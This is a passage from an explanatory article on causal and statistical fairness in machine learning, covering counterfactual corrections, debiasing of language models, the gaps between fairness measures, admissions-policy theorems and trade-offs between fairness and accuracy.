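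### Correcting only the unfair paths

With a full causal graph and its equations, a model's owner can remove some effects of the sensitive attribute and keep others. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019), Chiappa does this at prediction time by correcting the features that lie on unfair paths.

In the earlier hiring example, an applicant's political beliefs affected both their address and their record of community service. Suppose belonging to group 1 lowers the rating of an applicant's address by 10 points and the rating of their service by 4, and the model averages the two ratings. An applicant in group 1 has 40 for address and 60 for service, so the model's score is 50. If only the path through address is unfair, the owner raises the address rating to 50 and leaves the service rating at 60, which gives a score of 55. To meet full counterfactual fairness, the owner would also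 raise the service rating to 64, which gives a score of 57.

Correcting the address keeps more information than deleting it. Two members of group 1 with different addresses still have different ratings after the correction, and that difference may be relevant to the job, for instance because one lives much closer to the workplace.

In a linear model like this one, the correction is a simple addition. For more complicated models, Chiappa uses a neural network to infer a range of possible background factors for each person, calculates corrected predictions for several draws from that range, and averages them. This method requires much more from an owner than counterfactual averaging does, because someone must first fit the causal model to suitable data. Any mistake in the graph also affects the correction. For example, if address influenced community service, the owner would have to decide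 whether that longer path was fair too.

### Masking group words while a language model writes

A language model has no separate input for race or sex, but its owner can remove words that state them. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, run the model on two versions of a prompt, the original and one with placeholders instead of group words. At each step the model assigns a score to every possible next token, and the method blends the scores from the two versions:

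blended score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × masked score

In the main tests, λ was about 0.6. The method also rules out tokens that are too improbable under either the masked version or the blend.

Adjusting Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, to meet a causal criterion reduced the share of biased answers to a set of questions about stereotypes from 27% to 14%, compared with 19% for the best of three competing methods. On a hiring dataset, the gap between groups fell from 18.4 to 11.8 percentage points. Accuracy on four general tests fell by at most 0.4 points. The improvements are consistent across six bias benchmarks, although newer models may respond differently.

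Like counterfactual averaging, masking acts on explicit statements of group membership. It misses less obvious clues unless someone detects and masks those too. Fayyazi and colleagues also prove a statistical guarantee about how often the permitted tokens include the correct next one, but an answer made entirely of permitted tokens can still be unfair.

### Training a language model on matched prompts

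An owner with access to the weights can instead train a language model to treat matched prompts alike. In the Meta study *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male. They used AI models to write and label the pairs, following a policy they had developed with experts. In 1,737 pairs, the difference should not affect the answer, as with a request for cooking instructions. In 379, it should, for example because a health risk differs between the groups. In the remaining 466, the answers could reasonably be the same or different.

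The researchers started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that didn't mention people, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the pairs where group membership should not matter. The Qwen model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scored their quality, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Over 1,000 training steps, the answers became more helpful, but differences between the groups widened. Three AI judges rated whether answers gave the same advice, assumed the same ability, kept the same tone and avoided needless comments about the person's group. Ordinary training lowered all four scores. It also produced a larger gap between groups in DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions than any alternative training method did.

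The reward model was part of the cause. When Demir and colleagues changed only the group named in the prompt, the reward model scored the same answer higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8%. The advantage averaged about 0.24 points in both cases. A constant advantage does no harm, because training compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. But answers also earned a bonus of about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender when scored under the prompt that had produced them, which rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to the group.

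One remedy adds a penalty for any difference between the average rewards of the two prompts, μ₁ and μ₂:

penalty = ½ (μ₁ − μ₂)²

Rewards for different prompts may not be on the same scale, so Demir and colleagues also tested a version that scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. To compare answers under the female prompt, for example, a program first changes "he" to "she" and "man" to "woman" in the answers to the male prompt. It does the reverse for the male prompt. Training reduces the difference in reward between the two sets of answers under each prompt.

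The judges scored this version highest, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness. At the end of training, the reward model scored answers written for a prompt's own group 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than the converted answers, depending on the group. After ordinary training, the gap was larger for all four groups.

Another method trained the model to give each next token the same probability under both prompts. It did well on forced-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers. In one example, the model listed promoting gender inclusion among the duties of a female "change management executive" but not a male one. The two answers started similarly and diverged as the model wrote more.

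None of the methods prevented bias from growing. Matching average rewards still left the DiscrimEval gap far larger than it was before reinforcement learning. Equal average rewards also do not guarantee equal treatment, since two people can receive different advice that the reward model scores equally. The judges' scores are noisy too. Their agreement was 0.26 on the pairs where group membership should not matter, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

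The researchers also trained models on a mixture of prompts, applying the matching penalty only where group membership should not matter. The judges still gave these models good scores when the group was relevant. But the DiscrimEval gap was as large as with ordinary training, and the models did worse on questions that called for treating groups differently.

### Choosing the facts before the model writes

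When a language model writes profiles of fictional people, its owner can set the facts before it writes anything. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* describes a system that does this for requests such as a story about a 40-year-old woman's education, job and salary. The system estimates the distribution of these variables from survey data and gets a causal graph from a library or another language model. The user chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove, and may keep certain paths, such as the effect of sex on salary through education. The system then adjusts the data, draws a set of facts from the result, and has the language model write a story around them.

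The researchers tested the system with four language models and four datasets covering income, health and drug use. When they removed all three kinds of effect, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they kept the path through education, a larger salary gap remained, as intended.

These results depend little on the language model, which only has to repeat the facts correctly, and the system checks that it does. The method therefore suits models whose weights the owner cannot see. It does need survey data that represent the right population and a credible causal graph. It also controls only the facts it selects, so stories about a man and a woman with the same job and salary could still describe him as ambitious and her as caring.

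## What an adjustment does to the other measure, to accuracy and to outcomes

A language model trained on matched prompts may give the same answer when "he" becomes "she". But men and women differ in more than pronouns, so the model may still make more mistakes about one group than the other. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) scored the same models on both statistical and causal measures. They found only one earlier study of language models that had done so.

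### Biographies

Chen and colleagues trained models to predict which of 28 occupations a person has, using nearly 400,000 online biographies. Their statistical measure compares true positive rates for women and men, such as how often a model correctly identifies female and male surgeons as surgeons. Their causal measure swaps the gender words in each biography and compares the true positive rates for the female and male versions of the same texts.

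The statistical and causal measures can show gaps in opposite directions. One model, a logistic regression that sums a weight for each word, recognised female physicians 10.5 percentage points more often than male physicians, yet it did 0.5 points worse on the female versions of physicians' biographies than on the male versions. For pastors, the statistical gap was 1.3 points in women's favour and the causal gap was 8.8 points against them.

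Chen and colleagues then multiplied this model's weights for gender words by various numbers. Larger weights increased both gaps. With the weights set to zero, the model made the same prediction for both versions of a biography, so the causal gap disappeared for every occupation. The statistical gap remained for most occupations, because other words also differ between women's and men's biographies. Suppose a model recognises surgeons only by the word "trauma", which appears in the biographies of 60% of male surgeons and 40% of female surgeons. It will recognise male surgeons 20 percentage points more often, even though it ignores pronouns.

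Counterfactual data augmentation has the same limitation. The model sees each training text with both sets of gender words, so it learns not to rely on them, but it can still rely on "trauma". Reweighting instead makes rare combinations of gender and occupation, such as male nurses, count for more during training:

weight = share expected if gender and occupation were unrelated / actual share

This weakens the link between occupation and everything associated with gender, including words that nobody has listed. The table shows results for BERT, a small language model. The gaps are in percentage points, combined across occupations by taking the square root of the average squared gap.

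| Training method | Accuracy | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 7.47 | 1.46 |
| Augmentation | 95.65% | 6.49 | 0.14 |
| Reweighting | 95.51% | 4.63 | 0.38 |
| Both | 95.78% | 4.60 | 0.15 |

Augmentation removed 90% of the causal gap but changed the statistical gap by one point, which is about as much as it varied between training runs. Combining the two methods roughly matched the better method on each measure without reducing accuracy. Balancing the data a different way, by discarding texts from overrepresented groups, lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points.

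The stage of training at which augmentation is used matters too. Chen and colleagues tested a version of another small model, ALBERT, whose developers had used augmentation only in its initial training. After ordinary fine-tuning on the biographies, both of its gaps were slightly larger than those of standard ALBERT.

### Toxic comments

Reweighting reduced both gaps on biographies but widened the causal gap in detecting toxic online comments. In this table, a positive number means BERT flagged comments about women more often than comments about men.

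| Training method | Statistical gap in flags | Causal gap in flags |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.79 | +0.89 |
| Augmentation | −3.02 | +0.25 |
| Reweighting | −1.44 | +1.44 |
| Both | −1.76 | +0.33 |

The ordinary model flagged fewer comments about women, but changing a comment from male to female words made a flag more likely. Reweighting narrowed the statistical gap but widened the causal one, probably because it led the model to treat female words as a stronger sign of toxicity. In the training data, about 12.1% of the comments about men were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those about women, so the formula above counted each toxic comment about women as 1.08 comments and each toxic comment about men as 0.90.

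The narrower statistical gap was not clearly an improvement. Even a perfect classifier would flag comments about women about 2 points less often than comments about men, because a smaller share of them are toxic. Reweighting seems to have overcorrected. The ordinary model caught toxic comments about women 2.8 points less often than those about men, and the reweighted model caught them 2.1 points more often. With both methods, the difference was only 0.6 points. These effects are small, though. The increase in the causal gap amounts to about 30 of the 5,448 test comments.

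When combining the methods for biographies, Chen and colleagues gave each swapped copy the same weight as its original. On comments, that weighting left a statistical gap of 2.3 points, so they tried others and settled on a weight of 1 for every copy. A developer who uses their method would still need to measure both gaps on the new data.

### Photographs of faces

Jung and colleagues found a similar conflict in image classifiers. They used an image-editing model to change features such as beards and jawlines in test photographs. People checked the results and approved 230 edited photographs for a classifier that detects blond hair and 144 for one that detects smiles.

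A method called counterfactual pairing penalises a classifier for representing a face and its edited version differently. For blond hair, it cut the share of predictions that changed with the person's apparent sex from 10.26% to 2.53%, a difference of about 18 faces, but the equalized odds gap on real photographs rose from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points. For smiles, the share fell from 18.06% to 9.20% and the gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74 points. These modest increases are less serious than the gap of about 50 points that remained between real women and men for blond hair, even though the classifier treated original and edited faces almost alike.

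Jung and colleagues attribute this to clues such as hair length, which the edits leave unchanged. Pairing therefore does not discourage the classifier from using them. A classifier that can no longer use beards and jawlines may then rely on hair length more. To check, they edited hair length too:

| Method | Accuracy | Predictions that change with sex | Predictions that change with hair length | Equalized odds gap |
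|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.26% | 15.27% | 47.10 |
| Pairing | 94.1% | 2.53% | 20.37% | 51.01 |
| Pairing with a teacher | 93.1% | 4.44% | 10.85% | 13.23 |

A controlled experiment by Jung and colleagues supports this explanation. They added two kinds of visual noise to pictures of everyday objects, one to represent sex and the other to represent hair length. Pairing did worse on equalized odds as they strengthened the association between the two kinds of noise.

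The last row of the table shows the paper's remedy. It uses an ordinary classifier as a "teacher", averages the teacher's representations of the original and edited versions of each face, and trains a new classifier to match that average for both. The ordinary classifier relies less on hair length than the paired one does, and the new classifier inherits this. Nobody has to identify hair length as the problem in advance. The remedy lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on blond hair and 1.6 on smiles.

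Reweighting, a statistical method, also improved both measures for blond hair, cutting the equalized odds gap to 24.2 points and the share of changed predictions to 5.5%. For smiles, it changed neither measure much.

### Recent language models

BERT and ALBERT date from 2018 and 2019, and the face classifiers are small models that each detect one feature. Larger models may behave differently, but several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 rely on edited inputs alone. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) measures how often a system's ratings of customer-service calls flip, and how far its scores move, when an attribute in the transcript changes. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the meaning of answers to prompts that differ only in the social group they mention.

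*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) combines the two ideas in a measure called "group counterfactual fairness". An auditor samples many answers on the same topic for each of two groups and compares the two sets, which reduces the influence of random variation. But because the topic is held fixed, the measure does not compare real members of the groups. Meta's training study also used matched prompts, and Demir and colleagues looked for similar behaviour on the task instead of identical wording. Tests of this kind would miss the statistical gap that remained in the biographies after augmentation.

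### Fair admissions with fewer graduates and less diversity

A model can pass a fairness test and still lead to worse outcomes. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that this is almost always true of policies that satisfy the main causal definitions. In their example, a college has a limited number of places and knows each applicant's race and test score. The value of admitting an applicant with record x is

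u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × g(x)

where g(x) is 1 for members of an underrepresented group and 0 for everyone else. Decision-makers can disagree about λ, the importance of diversity, as long as it is not negative. A value of ¼ means that membership of the group counts as much as a 25-point higher chance of graduating. One policy strongly dominates another if it needs no extra places and every decision-maker prefers it.

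The proof is easiest to follow for counterfactual equalized odds, which in this example requires equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate if admitted, and also among people who would not.

1. Everyone ranks the applicants within a group in the same order. Any policy that no other policy dominates must therefore admit the applicants above some threshold in each group, so with two groups there are two thresholds to choose.
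2. The number of places and the requirement for people who would graduate together determine both thresholds.
3. The same thresholds must also give equal admission rates among people who would not graduate. The college has nothing left to adjust, so this can happen only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicants would break it.

"Almost always" means in every case except such coincidences. Similar arguments apply to principal fairness, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found the best policy under each causal definition for λ = ¼. For each definition, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group.

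Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, because it required the college to admit applicants by a lottery in which everyone had the same chance. This follows if an applicant with any test score could have had any other score as a member of the other group. The chance of the applicant most likely to be admitted must then equal the average over all the records that the same applicant might have had in the other group. Nobody has a higher chance, so the average can be that high only if everyone in the other group has the same chance. Applying the requirement to the rest of the first group gives them this chance too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

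An invented example shows how much a lottery can reduce the number of graduates. A college has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, half of them from the underrepresented group. That group has 100 high scorers, and the other has 200. If admitted, 90% of high scorers and 50% of the other applicants would graduate.

| Policy | Students from the underrepresented group | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
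| Lottery among all applicants | 50 | 62 |
| 60 high scorers from the underrepresented group, 40 from the other | 60 | 90 |
| Lottery among high scorers, ignoring race | 33 | 90 |

The second policy dominates the first. The third does not, because it admits fewer students from the underrepresented group.

### What the admissions theorem assumes

The theorem compares fair policies with every possible alternative, including ones the law may forbid. In the example, the better policy selects applicants by race. A college that is not allowed to do this must choose between the two lotteries, and neither dominates the other. Most decision-makers would prefer the lottery among high scorers, but someone with a λ above about 1.7 would prefer the lottery among all applicants.

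The theorem also applies only to people who agree on how to rank the applicants within each group and who judge a policy by its results. A decision-maker who wanted to reward talent that poor schooling had hidden might rank applicants differently. Someone who thinks colleges owe applicants equal treatment whatever the results would reject the comparison. The theorem shows how much worse the results of these people's principles are by other people's standards, but it doesn't show that the principles are wrong.

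The result also applies to policies that meet a criterion exactly, and it doesn't show how much worse they are than the policy that dominates them. The difference may be slight, and a policy that allows a small gap may not be dominated.

The most important assumption for counterfactual fairness is that an applicant's value to the college in one group does not determine their value in the other. The earlier test-score model violates this assumption because everyone in group 1 loses exactly 10 points. In that model, a threshold 10 points lower for group 1 is counterfactually fair and need not be dominated. If the correlation between a person's two scores is below 1, as in Silva's examples, that threshold is no longer counterfactually fair, and only a lottery is. Nilforoshan and colleagues think an exact shift is unlikely, since race probably affects scores in complex ways that vary between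 people. But no data can establish this correlation, so a college cannot know whether it could use test scores and still satisfy exact counterfactual fairness.

Nilforoshan and colleagues use the same argument to prove that their result about dominated policies holds for ordinary equalized odds, a statistical definition, as well as for causal ones. The result does not hold for demographic parity, because equal admission rates and the number of places determine the two thresholds, and the definition imposes no third requirement. The resulting policy is the best one for some value of λ, provided it admits at least as many students from the underrepresented group as a policy that only maximised graduates.

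They recommend choosing the policy with the best expected results and giving diversity an explicit weight, such as λ. This still requires causal reasoning, because the college must estimate how admission affects each applicant's chance of graduating. The decision-makers would also have to agree on the value of λ.

### Accuracy in an unbiased population

Anthis and Veitch question the usual estimates of how much accuracy a fair model loses. Researchers normally test a fair model on data from the same biased source as its training data, so a model that reproduces the bias scores well. Anthis and Veitch prove that the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on the biased data can also be the most accurate of all predictors in an unbiased population.

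The proof covers two of the three causal settings. If the bias comes from selection on predictors, as with a bank that has data only on its own customers, the result needs no further condition on base rates. If it comes from selection on the label, the overall base rate must be the same in the biased data and the unbiased population. The result is not guaranteed in the third setting, measurement error, because the training data do not contain the true labels.

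To test this, Anthis and Veitch added a simulated protected attribute to the Adult income data and introduced each bias in turn. Their fair predictor averages an ordinary model's predictions for both values of the attribute, much like counterfactual averaging. The table shows accuracy.

| Bias introduced | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, unbiased data | Fair, unbiased data |
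|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

When the bias came from measurement error or selection on the label, the fair predictor was less accurate than the ordinary model on the biased data but more accurate on the unbiased data. Part of the gain came from not using the attribute. After selection on the label, a model trained without the attribute was 86.5% accurate on the unbiased data, almost the same as the fair predictor. After measurement error, such a model was 81.1% accurate, about halfway between the ordinary model and the fair predictor, which was itself well below the 86.7% of a model trained on unbiased data.

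The theorem is a good answer to someone who uses biased data to measure what is lost by imposing fairness, but it does not refute Nilforoshan and colleagues. It relies on the earlier assumption that the association is "purely spurious", which fails in the admissions example because race affects schooling, which affects whether applicants graduate. The harm in that example would remain even if the college removed any selection bias from its data.

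### The cost of removing each path

When group membership affects the outcome, a developer may want to know how much removing each causal path would reduce accuracy. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) measure the increase in prediction error after removing the direct, indirect or spurious effect. The three increases add up to the total increase, but each depends on the order of removal, so Plečko and Bareinboim average each one over all six orders. A developer can then compare the paths by how much removing each one narrows the gap between groups per unit of added error.

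They estimated these costs on the COMPAS data, using AUC to measure accuracy:

| Effect removed | Loss of AUC | Reduction in the racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Negligible | Not stated |
| Indirect, through criminal history and charge | About 12 points | 5 points |
| Spurious, through age and sex | About 6 points | 3 points |

Removing the spurious effect reduced the gap slightly more for each point of AUC lost. Removing all three effects would lower AUC by about 18 points. Tools that predict re-offending typically have an AUC of around 70%, and 50% is no better than chance, so little predictive power would remain. For a model that predicted salaries from 2018 United States census data, removing the direct effect of sex gave the best trade-off, reducing the gap substantially with little extra error. Removing the indirect effect added the most error. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that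 causal fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension.

Part of this loss of accuracy comes from controlling each path separately. In an invented linear model, half the population has A = 1, the mediator is M = A + V, and the outcome is Y = A + M plus noise. V is a background factor with variance 1 that group membership does not affect. The table shows how much higher the mean squared error of each fair linear predictor is than that of the best linear predictor, A + M.

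| Requirement | Best fair predictor | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| No direct effect | M plus a constant | 0.25 |
| No direct or indirect effect | A constant | 2 |
| Counterfactual fairness | M − A plus a constant | 1 |

The predictor M − A equals V, so it is counterfactually fair and keeps the individual differences that group membership did not cause. The path-by-path requirement forbids it because the direct and indirect effects of A on it cancel out instead of each being zero. Half of the loss of accuracy in the second row therefore comes from discarding V. A developer who wants to remove all effects of an attribute should compare this loss with that of a counterfactually fair predictor before deciding that fairness reduces accuracy too much.

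### The cost of statistical constraints

Plečko and Bareinboim point out that studies finding little or no trade-off with accuracy often examine equalized odds or calibration. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so enforcing it may reduce accuracy only slightly when a model predicts well. The most accurate possible score is calibrated, and improving calibration can improve accuracy. Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, by contrast, can rule out perfect prediction.

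Equalized odds can still be expensive if the model predicts poorly for one group. In Hardt and colleagues' credit-score example, it cost the lender about a fifth of the maximum profit. In Cruz and Hardt's comparison on tabular data, no training-time method clearly beat applying group thresholds to the best available model, which makes that approach a practical benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' study of biographies, reweighting barely reduced performance but left more than half of the statistical gap in place.

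All these losses depend on the label. If the salaries in the census data partly reflect discrimination against women, a model that removes the direct effect of sex will predict them less accurately, and Plečko and Bareinboim's method will count part of the correction as error. They report that some European Court of Justice rulings have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as support for a claim of business necessity. An employer could use that argument to keep a model that reproduces the discrimination in its salary data, because correcting the model would lower its measured accuracy.
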